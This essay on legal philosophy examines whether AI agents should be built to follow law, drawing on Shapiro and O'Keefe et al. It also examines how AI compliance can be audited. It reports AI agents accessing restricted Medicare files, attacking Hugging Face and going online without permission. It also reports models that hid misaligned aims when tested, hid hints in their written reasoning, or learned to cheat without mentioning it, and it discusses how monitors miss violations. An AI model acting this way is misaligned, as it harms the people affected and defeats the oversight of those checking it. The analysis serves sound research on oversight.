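Sherwin's main objection is that although it may be rational to commit to following a rule in every case, it isn't rational to follow the rule when it appears to require the wrong outcome. Suppose Ben sees a $70 coat that Ana needs, reduced from $200, in a shop that closes in ten minutes. If he is sure that she would want it, Sherwin sees no reason for him to walk away just because he once agreed to the $50 rule. Part of the answer is that Ben's own record is evidence. If he was equally sure about a dozen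 earlier bargains and was usually wrong, he should be less sure about the coat. This doesn't answer every case, because even a poor judge of bargains can sometimes see that he has found one.

Farrell (2011) asks whether Shapiro has shown that a theory of law's nature has any implications for legal practice. Shapiro does show how such a theory could affect the choice of an interpretive method, but this doesn't settle whether a judge should use that method. Shapiro says that deferring to a legal system's designers is an effective way to achieve law's aims if they are basically trustworthy, and that people may have no reason to defer if they aren't.

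The case of Albie Sachs, the detained South African lawyer, shows how much depends on that condition. The parliament that passed the 1963 detention law let the police hold people without trial and barred the courts from ordering their release, so it plainly trusted the police and distrusted judges. A judge who applied Shapiro's three steps might well have concluded that the police could decide whether Sachs could have books, and refused his request for them. Shapiro could agree that this was the law and still say that the judge shouldn't have enforced it. The judge would need a moral reason to defer to that parliament, and she couldn't get one by studying whom it trusted.

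## Why hold AI systems to law rather than to their own moral reasoning?

Shapiro wrote about human judges, whose strengths and weaknesses other people know fairly well. People know much less about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. Suppose a landlord manages his flats with an agent that can send notices, book locksmiths and reply to tenants. He tells it to get a tenant out by Friday, but the law requires 60 days' notice. The agent's developer could have built it to do whatever the landlord says, to do what it concludes is fair, or to follow the 60-day rule.

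In *Law-Following AI*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that where the stakes are high, developers should build agents that obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. They don't call themselves normative positivists, but a normative positivist can use much of their argument.

### What a law-following agent does

O'Keefe and colleagues focus their proposal on future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, though they expect less capable agents to raise most of the same problems. They think the case is strongest for agents that do the work of government officials, and they are unsure how far to extend it to agents working for private users. They don't insist that agents obey every law, and they care much more about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and the basic law of compensation for injuries, than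 about the rules on jaywalking.

Earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can read statutes and cases in ordinary language. They expect future agents to look up the law, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

A law-following agent is loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its user and the risk seems worth taking. A henchman may obey the law most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid attention. In one of their imagined cases, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human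 soldiers would have had a duty to refuse the order, and law-following agents would have refused it. Today, anyone who wants to seize power needs the help of many soldiers, police officers and clerks. Any of them may refuse, and AI henchmen would remove that obstacle.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) place the proposal within a wider field that uses law to guide the design of AI systems. They regard compliance with law as a "lower bound" on good behaviour and expect developers to need other safeguards.

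### Duties without personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could give an AI agent duties even though a computer program can't be sued or jailed. It could treat the agent as a *legal actor*, meaning something that can act and has duties, without making it a legal person with rights of its own. The law already separates rights from duties for small children, who have many rights and few duties. The main historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They also say that if a knife could detect that it was about to be used for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

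*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) makes a similar point without proposing any change in the legal status of AI systems. If a company founder leaves an AI agent to write financial forecasts for investors, the forecasts may contain claims that would be fraudulent if a human made them. The agent's conduct then either complies with the law or violates it, whatever the agent's legal status.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a prison to show why holding humans liable may not be enough. A warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. The agent isn't a "person" under the relevant statute, it deceived the medical staff,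 and the state may be immune.

A legislature could close this gap by letting the prisoner sue the government, which O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest. But money wouldn't restore his sight, so an agent that doesn't forge notes would be better. Since a fine or a prison sentence has no effect on a program, its "duty" is mainly a standard that its developers and users must make it meet. O'Keefe and colleagues insist that these people remain responsible.

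### The argument in premises

A normative positivist could defend law-following agents with the following argument. It combines claims from these works with others that don't appear in them in this form.

| Claim | Stated or reconstructed |
|---|---|
| People can identify some legal duties from public sources. | O'Keefe and colleagues say that people widely agree on which sources of law have authority. The further point, that some duties then require no moral judgment to identify, is a reconstruction. |
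| Outsiders can compare an agent's conduct with those duties. | O'Keefe and colleagues propose testing agents for compliance before governments use them. The emphasis on outsiders is a reconstruction. |
| Nobody can yet check an agent's moral reasoning equally well. | O'Keefe and colleagues say that legal arguments are much easier to evaluate than ethical ones. Applying this to an agent's own moral reasoning is a reconstruction. |
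| So, for those duties, outsiders can verify compliance without relying on the agent's moral reasoning. | This conclusion is a reconstruction. |

If the landlord's agent has the locks changed, the tenant's adviser can compare that date with the date on the notice without knowing how the agent works or what it would say about the ethics of eviction. If the developer had instead told the agent to be fair, it might give a persuasive argument that 30 days was enough. The adviser would then have to decide whether the argument was right and whether its reasons had actually produced the decision.

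Outsiders can verify that an agent complied without knowing its reasons, but they may need to know something about those reasons to predict whether it will comply again. An agent that gave 60 days' notice in March may have done so only because someone was watching. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which AI systems recognised that they were being tested for safety, and sometimes concealed that their aims differed from their developers'.

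The conclusion also doesn't explain why anyone should prefer verifiable conduct to morally better conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues give a reason that resembles Waldron's. They argue that in a republic the law has more legitimacy than values that developers choose for themselves, and that courts can settle disputes about the law, whereas ethics has no such procedure. In early 2024, for example, Google's image generator, which the company had adjusted to show a variety of people, produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers in 1943. Many critics concluded that AI companies were imposing their employees' politics on everyone else.

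### How much discretion should an agent have?

Shapiro's idea of an economy of trust suggests that the less people have established about an agent's competence and motives, the less freedom it should have in interpreting the law. His theory is about human officials, but the reasoning applies quite well to AI systems. Dworkin's method, for example, requires moral philosophy, which Kolt and colleagues think AI systems can't yet do effectively, though they expect improvement. The evidence of concealment is also a reason to doubt these systems' motives.

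An agent with limited discretion doesn't have to read every text literally. When a text is unclear, it can usually stop and ask someone, as Prussian judges once had to. But O'Keefe and colleagues say agents would be far less useful if they had to consult a human lawyer about every legal question. It seems sensible to require them to ask when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. Even this rule has exceptions, because waiting can also break the law. An agent in charge of a prisoner's medicine can't stop giving it while a lawyer considers a question about the prescription.

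An AI agent shouldn't decide how much discretion it deserves, because if its judgment is poor, it may also misjudge its own reliability. Shapiro had the same worry about overconfident judges. The people who deploy the agent can start with narrow limits and relax them as its record improves. It's less clear whose trust should determine those limits, because the developer, the user and the legislature may disagree. For an agent that exercises government power, the legislature has the best claim, since voters can hold its members to account.

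### Reasonable care and intention

Many important legal duties don't fit the argument. Kolt and colleagues want an AI system that diagnoses patients to meet the legal standard of care, and O'Keefe and colleagues include the basic law of injuries in their proposal. Much of that law requires "reasonable care", a standard that people can't apply without evaluating the conduct.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the agent predict what a court would decide. This replaces an evaluation with a question of fact, much as a driver might ask what Montana's judges had said about driving at 85 miles per hour. The agent's prediction would have to exclude wins obtained by means such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence. American federal judges already make similar predictions when they apply state law and the state's highest court hasn't ruled on the point. But many rules that bind governments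 never reach a court, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on. An outsider checking the agent would also need to make a prediction, which might differ from the agent's.

A legislature could instead write more specific rules for AI agents. An agent can consult 1,000 detailed provisions more easily than a driver can, so Campbell's demand for specific rules is easier to meet here. But the people who check the agent still have to understand the provisions.

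Another difficulty is intention. Fraud normally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and philosophers disagree about whether a program can know or intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer people's intentions from their conduct and circumstances. For an AI agent, a court could look at its instructions, the reasoning that some systems write before they answer, and perhaps one day its internal workings.

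An AI system's written reasoning may not show what actually produced its answer. This matters for the positivist argument, which was supposed to make it unnecessary for outsiders to rely on evidence about an agent's reasoning. They rely on that evidence again when they have to establish the agent's intentions.

Another suggestion from O'Keefe and colleagues fits better. The rule for agents could leave out the mental element, so that an agent breaks it by making any false statement to obtain someone's property. An outsider would then only have to check whether the statement was false. The rule would be harsher than the one for humans, since an agent that innocently repeated its user's lie would violate it. It would be unfair to imprison a person under such a rule, but it is acceptable as a design standard, even if it makes agents rather cautious when selling. The suggestion doesn't work for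 attempted crimes, because an attempt may do no harm and be wrong mainly because of the intention behind it.

### Loopholes

An AI agent can obey every rule and still behave badly. Suppose the landlord's agent gives 60 days' notice but also schedules a lawful inspection at seven every morning, hoping the tenant will leave early. A human landlord could do this too, but an AI agent could search the housing code for such gaps much faster, and thousands of copies could use the same gap before the legislature met to discuss it.

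The agent could avoid some of these abuses by reading the inspection rule in light of its purpose, but that requires the discretion that people had reason to withhold. Predicting a court's ruling would help where a judge would treat the inspections as harassment. Where the law does allow something harmful, the best answer is Kolt and colleagues' view that legal compliance is only a minimum. Developers and users need other limits for conduct that is lawful but cruel.

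A capable agent might also get the law changed. Kolt expects agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law as well as being subject to it. If they do, the law will be a weaker check on them, because they will have influenced the standard people judge them by.

### Unjust law and control of the law

Albie Sachs's detention in apartheid South Africa shows the danger of agents that obey the law too strictly. The detention was legal, so a law-following agent in the police force would have had no legal reason to refuse to carry it out. O'Keefe and colleagues base the law's legitimacy on democratic lawmaking and constitutional checks, so their argument does not support obeying a parliament that excluded most of the population.

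O'Keefe and colleagues can also point out that their proposal forbids agents to act illegally but doesn't require them to do everything that is legal. It expressly leaves room for agents to reason morally, so a developer could build an agent that refused a lawful but cruel order. This doesn't help when the law requires the cruelty, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law sometimes requires immoral acts.

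An agent limited only by law will do what its user wants wherever no law applies. Critics add that legislators wrote most laws for the technology of their time, and that applying those laws literally to a new invention could give absurd results. O'Keefe and colleagues expect legislatures to pass new laws for agents. Until they do, an agent that stops to ask in such cases at least leaves the decision to a human.

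The wrong people can gain control over how even good laws are interpreted. An American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI agents working there should be able to reject them. If they can't, a president might get around a prohibition by reinterpreting it. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a single trial judge could change how every law-following agent in the country behaves. Hobbes wanted the sovereign to appoint all interpreters of the law to guard against crafty ones, but that would make this problem worse.

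O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law governing agents. This would protect people from one eccentric judge, but not from a government that had packed the courts. Human officials provide some protection because they disagree with one another, whereas ten thousand copies of an agent might all accept a dubious interpretation on the same day.

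### What if agents obeyed everything?

Many laws work tolerably well only because people don't follow them to the letter. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials sometimes adopt rules they don't expect anyone to enforce in full, because simple rules are easier to draft and administer. A town council might ban all street trading but ignore children selling lemonade. If every family's AI agent refused to order the lemons, the ban would have an effect the council never wanted.

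Perfect obedience could also slow legal change. People often challenge a law by breaking it and defending themselves in court, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They would therefore let agents take some legal risks and require strict obedience only to the more important laws.

That is a good answer to the lemonade problem, but someone has to decide which laws matter. If each developer decides privately, its own values will again shape the system's behavior, through its choice of laws. A legislature could instead publish a list of the laws that matter for agents in government work, so that outsiders would know what to check. It could leave other laws to the mixture of caution and tolerance that people already apply to them.

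### Acceptance of law or cultivated judgment

O'Keefe and colleagues use two ideas from legal philosophy to distinguish henchmen from law-following agents. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote of a "bad man" who cares about the law only to avoid its penalties. Hart described an *internal point of view*, from which people accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and for criticising others, even if they don't think the rule is morally right. O'Keefe and colleagues think developers can build agents that behave as if they accepted the law in this way, whether or not a program can really accept anything.

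An agent of this kind would give the 60 days' notice even if nobody would find out that it hadn't. This design is clearly better than the henchman's but harder to verify, because the two agents behave identically whenever breaking the law offers no advantage.

Anthropic has taken another approach with its AI system, Claude. In 2023 it used a list of short principles, one of which was to prefer the response least associated with illegal activity. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic relies mainly on cultivating good values and judgment, and explains the reasons for what it asks. It accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. These points resemble Campbell's and Scalia's arguments for rules. But Anthropic also argues that rules fail in situations the people who wrote them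 didn't foresee, and that training a system to follow narrow rules rigidly might damage its character more generally.

Anthropic absolutely prohibits Claude from doing a few things where a mistake could be disastrous, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass killing. For now, it also asks Claude to place a high priority on not undermining human oversight, even above its broader ethical judgment. When Claude disagrees with an instruction, Anthropic wants it to object or decline rather than take drastic action on its own. Respect for law is one of the values Claude should weigh, and its conscience is a safeguard when the law permits something terrible.

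An agent held to law and an agent guided by its own moral judgment would often act the same way. Both should refuse to kill the president's opponent. They could differ in Sachs's case, where the agent guided by judgment could refuse to help detain him even though the detention was legal. This is a serious advantage of relying on moral judgment. But when such an agent refuses a lawful order, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether its judgment was good. Although they can read Anthropic's constitution, the people who wrote it were not elected.

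A developer of law-following agents makes contestable choices too. Kolt and colleagues list several, including which country's law applies, which areas of law to cover, and whether to read statutes by their text or their purpose. So holding an agent to law reduces the developer's influence but doesn't remove it.

An AI system could also be designed to use both law and moral judgment. Its moral judgment could give it additional reasons to refuse, but never permission to break the laws on a published list. Outsiders could still check whether it complied with those laws without trusting its judgment, at least for laws that forbid acts rather than require them. A wise agent that was free to break the law would sometimes get a better result, for example when breaking a minor law would prevent a great harm, but the combined design is safer as long as nobody can reliably tell whether an agent is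 wise or only confident.

The additional refusals also need limits. If an AI agent in a housing office refused to process any eviction with less than 120 days' notice, it would be overriding the voters who chose 60, as Waldron's judge did when she preferred her own number. Refusal is easier to justify when the order is to lock someone up without trial. If the agent refused, the official who gave the order would have to find a person to carry it out, and that person might refuse too.

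## How well can an AI system's legal compliance be checked?

If a legislature published a list of laws for AI agents, somebody would still have to check whether the agents obeyed it. A *compliance audit* is such a check by someone other than the system and its developer. The auditor states the legal requirement, records what the system did, applies the requirement to the record, and has somebody review the verdict. A traffic warden ticketing a badly parked car completes the first three steps in a minute, and a tribunal does the fourth if the driver appeals. An AI agent is harder to audit because it may take millions of actions, and the company that built it usually holds the only full record of them.

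### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, opened non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, describes how the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

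An auditor would start with the law. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie names a relevant federal offence, unauthorised access to restricted data. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits this offence by intentionally causing access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Data is restricted if an access control system protects it, and access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to that access.

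Whether the access was authorised is largely a social fact. The auditor has to find out whether Services Australia, which runs the portal, had put the files behind a control and whether it let the public open them. She can learn this from the agency's settings and staff, without deciding whether health statistics ought to be public. Under the Code, an ulterior purpose doesn't by itself make access unauthorised, so she also doesn't need to judge why anyone wanted the files.

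Entitlement isn't always so clear. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), an American police officer had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's rules. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. The justices agreed on what he had done but disagreed about what the words of the statute meant.

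Permission from OpenAI wouldn't have made the access lawful either. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a human agent has implied authority to do whatever she reasonably understands her task to require. If her employer tells her to send a document overnight, she may choose the courier. But her employer can't authorise her to break the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in software. Current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or who is responsible for it.

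### Whose knowledge counts?

The offence also requires intention and knowledge, which can't be determined from the agency's settings. Hattie says that an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had them, which he thinks would be very difficult when the agent did something its operator didn't direct or foresee. OpenAI has said that its models took "actions we did not intend".

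No court has tested this. In November the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A government review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models engage in harmful conduct. As the review describes it, a prosecutor would have to show that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Nobody would have to establish what the agent knew, but an auditor would have to decide which steps were reasonable, as Montana's patrol officers had to decide which speeds were reasonable.

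The government also plans to make companies report such incidents. Compliance would be easy to check if the duty had a fixed deadline. OpenAI had noted the Medicare incident internally by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later, so it would clearly have missed a 72-hour limit, for example. The announcements so far have used the words "rapidly" and "immediately", whose meaning is easier to dispute.

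### Who keeps the record?

Services Australia didn't notice the access when it happened. OpenAI found it almost two months later, in a review of billions of its agents' test and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. OpenAI deserves some credit for sending the email, though late. But an audit that relies on self-reporting won't catch breaches that companies don't disclose.

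Reading the records is also expensive. OpenAI was using its own models to help review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The review reaches back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Few universities or regulators could afford to repeat it.

Outside investigators also depend on the company for access. In July 2026, in a separate incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and spent roughly $400,000 on fees for using AI models. OpenAI chose the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The Medicare access took place a week before that period began. METR wasn't looking for it and wasn't at fault for missing it, but auditors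 can't establish what happened outside the dates a company lets them examine.

Websites keep records too, and an auditor could compare a sample of them with the developer's. If a website had logged a visit that the developer's records lacked, the developer's records would be incomplete. This works only if the website can tell whose agent visited it. Blycha and colleagues propose a public register that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, with a check of the applicable rules each time the agent acts. They list testing the design in practice among their open questions, but it would make records more useful to outsiders.

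The record should include refusals. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 40 scholars in Cambridge, gives the example of a law-following agent that has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women. The agent might then refuse a man's request but carry out the same one from a woman. Each refusal could look cautious alone, and an auditor would discover the discrimination only by comparing many of them.

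### Turning law into code

To check millions of actions, an auditor needs a computer to apply the law, so somebody has to put the law into a form that a computer can use. The results can depend greatly on who does this. In an early experiment, described in "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?" (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute. They asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write programs that would compare it with the speed limits and issue mock tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while another issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

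The programmers had the same data and the same numerical limits, so they weren't disagreeing about what was "reasonable". But a speed limit doesn't specify whether a driver who stays two miles per hour over it for ten minutes has committed one offence or hundreds, or whether the police should ignore such a small excess. A patrol officer settles both questions without much thought when deciding whether to stop the car, but the programmers had to settle them in advance, and most people affected by a program would never see how. One group worked from a legally reviewed specification, and their programs still differed, but less.

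This is awkward for normative positivists, because a numerical speed limit is their model of a clear rule. They can reply that the legislature should also answer the remaining questions, or at least publish an official program for people to criticise.

Many newer experiments have used tax law. In *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025), William Jurayj, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme combined language models with a program that reasons by formal logic. The combination did much better when the tax rules had already been translated into logic and the model could consult similar cases while translating the facts. On TaxCalcBench, a 2025 test by the company Column Tax, the best model working alone correctly calculated fewer than a third of a simplified set of federal tax returns. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably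 do better.

The combination suits an audit because the logic program applies its rules the same way every time, but mistakes can still enter when someone translates the statute or a model translates the facts. Outsiders can read and dispute the translated statute once, but they would have to check the translated facts case by case. Lawfare describes a related technique that lays out each step of a legal argument with the authority for it, which researchers have tried on American trade secret law and the European right to a fair trial. In 2026, researchers were still working to combine such techniques with language models.

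### Models as interpreters and judges

A language model can also apply a rule directly, without anyone translating it into code, but different models may read the rule differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Luxi He and colleagues tested this by asking a panel of language models whether responses in 5,000 scenarios, taken from real chatbot conversations, complied with principles like those developers write for AI systems. They then rewrote principles that caused disagreement, as a legislature might amend a statute, and gave the models rules of interpretation similar to the canons lawyers use. Each change made the models agree significantly more often.

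This is encouraging for Campbell, who wanted clearer drafting of laws and a fixed way of reading them. But models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistake. Rewriting a principle to end a disagreement also means choosing a side, so an auditor who does the rewriting is doing part of the legislature's job.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant didn't. This matched the law students' results and was the opposite of the judges'. Posner and Saran changed the model's instructions to try to make it decide more like a judge, but this didn't work. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they gave Klerman and Spamann's car accident case to a newer model, GPT-5. It always reached the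 result they treated as legally correct, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time.

An auditor might well prefer a judge like GPT-5. But in both experiments the model received a tidy set of facts and legal materials, whereas an auditor of the Medicare agent would start from long computer logs. Results from running one case many times also apply only to that case, not to the law in general. Where the applicable law was a flexible standard, people could reasonably dispute which result was correct.

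AI models have improved rapidly on broader legal tests. Lawfare reports that GPT-5 scores almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a standard test of legal tasks. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. Workshop participants also gave reasons for caution about such tests: a model may have seen the questions in training, the questions may not resemble real work, and law varies from country to country. A high mark in an American exam is only weak evidence that a model can apply Australia's Criminal Code.

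Models might even help with words like "reasonable". When jurors decide whether someone was negligent, they tend to give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, and one study found the same pattern in language models' judgments. A model could therefore predict what jurors would say, but this wouldn't show that the jurors were right. Another proposal from the workshop would treat an AI system as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same activity. Normative positivists should like this test because it replaces an evaluation with a count. However, it only works for activities with many recorded accidents, and it can't establish whether a particular act was careless.

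### How many alarms would be false?

Some tests measure how often AI agents break rules, and others measure how often checkers notice violations. In December 2025, Miles Li and colleagues published a test of agents with 40 scenarios in which an agent must reach a performance target but an ethical, legal or safety constraint gets in the way. The 12 models tested had violation rates from 1.3 to 71.4 per cent, and nine of them were between 30 and 50 per cent. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the scenarios were designed to tempt the models. The rates also combine illegal conduct with conduct that is only unethical, and an auditor of legal compliance would need to separate the two.

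ShieldAgent, a checker that Zhaorun Chen, Mintong Kang and Bo Li introduced in 2025, extracts rules from policy documents and tests another agent's actions against them. It caught about 90 per cent of the violations in its tests. A checker's usefulness also depends on how often it flags permitted actions and how rare violations are.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 1,000 of them illegal, and a checker catches 95 per cent of the illegal actions but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legal ones. It will flag 950 actions correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 9 per cent of its 10,940 flags will be right. The table shows how this percentage changes if the agent breaks the law more or less often.

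| Illegal actions in a million | Illegal actions flagged | Legal actions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | about 49% |

The better an agent behaves, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. Reviewing all 10,940 flags at ten minutes each would take one person about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year.

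The auditor could run the flagged actions through a second checker with the same error rates. If the two made their mistakes independently, about 900 correct flags and 100 wrong ones would remain, so 90 per cent would be right. But two language models are likely to misjudge some of the same cases, so the real improvement would be smaller. Reducing the original checker's false alarms would help more. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of legal actions, about half its flags would be right.

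The 50 illegal actions that the checker missed are a worse problem, because they are hidden among 989,060 unflagged actions. That is about one in 20,000, so someone who reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding none. To estimate how many violations a checker misses, an auditor has to plant some known ones and count how many it finds, but the planted ones may be easier to spot than real ones.

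### What reviewers do with a warning

A correct flag doesn't help if the reviewer dismisses it. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity among its agents. The staff on call investigated and decided that the agents' test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. False alarms may not have influenced this decision, but they generally make such mistakes more likely, because a reviewer who dismisses every flag is usually right if nine in ten are false.

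The review of the Medicare incident was slow but more independent. OpenAI's email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's security staff then investigated and had confirmed the weakness in the portal by 15 September. They could check that much on the agency's own systems, without relying on OpenAI's account.

A fair review should also let someone argue that the checker was wrong. Some participants in the Cambridge workshop thought a fair finding against an AI agent might require giving it something like a right to counsel and appeal. For now it makes more sense to give those rights to the developer or the user, who would bear the consequences and could explain why a flagged action was legal. Waldron's reasons for valuing hearings apply to developers and users in any case.

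### Why a system's reasons are weak evidence of intention

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that agents should consult a set of rules before each important action and keep their written reasoning as a record for auditors. This record could help auditors reconstruct what happened. But Bandara and colleagues accept that the same question about the same rules can produce different answers on different runs. So if an auditor later asks the system whether an action was allowed, its answer may differ from the one it acted on.

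The written reasoning may also leave out what influenced the system. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In one kind of hint, the model was told that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned this kind 41 per cent of the time and R1 only 19 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may mention hints more or less often. Spamann and Klöhn's federal judges don't seem to have described their own reasoning reliably either.

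Penalising a system for what it writes can make this evidence less reliable. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating on programming tasks could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. If prosecutors began to rely on sentences such as "I'm not allowed to open this file", developers would have a reason to train agents not to write them.

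Even if an AI agent's written reasoning is honest, it might not establish the intention that a statute requires. Suppose an agent wrote that it needed some files to answer a question about medical spending. That would show what the agent was trying to do, but not that it knew it was unauthorised to access them. It would show even less about what anyone at the company that deployed the agent knew.

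The Cambridge workshop discussed another approach, which defines a system's intention as whatever best explains its behaviour and predicts what it will do next. Most participants favoured some version of this for AI systems, though they were evenly split about using it for humans, and many doubted that AI systems have mental states at all. An auditor could apply this approach by running the agent again under different conditions. If the agent used an official request form whenever one was available, she could infer that it mainly wanted the data. If it still went to the restricted files, she would have some reason to think it didn't care about permission. Such tests give better evidence than the agent's own explanation, but she can run them only if the developer gives her access to the same agent.

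### The auditor's model and the untested agent

When OpenAI uses its own models to check its agents for misconduct, the models may share the agents' blind spots. An outside auditor could use another company's model and publish how many planted violations that model missed. The public would then have to trust the auditor's judgment about which planted actions were illegal, though a panel of lawyers could check a sample of those judgments.

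She would also need to test the right agent. The one that opened the Medicare files was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so she would have learned nothing about it even if ChatGPT had passed every test. OpenAI said the access happened while it was evaluating the model. Developers usually run such tests to find out whether a system is safe to release, but this one had effects outside the company while the model was still unreleased. A system may also behave better when it recognises that it's being tested, as the research on concealment suggests.

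Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models independently and to penalise companies that refuse. Those assessments would cover cases like this one only if they included unreleased models with internet access and the assessors could choose which records to read.
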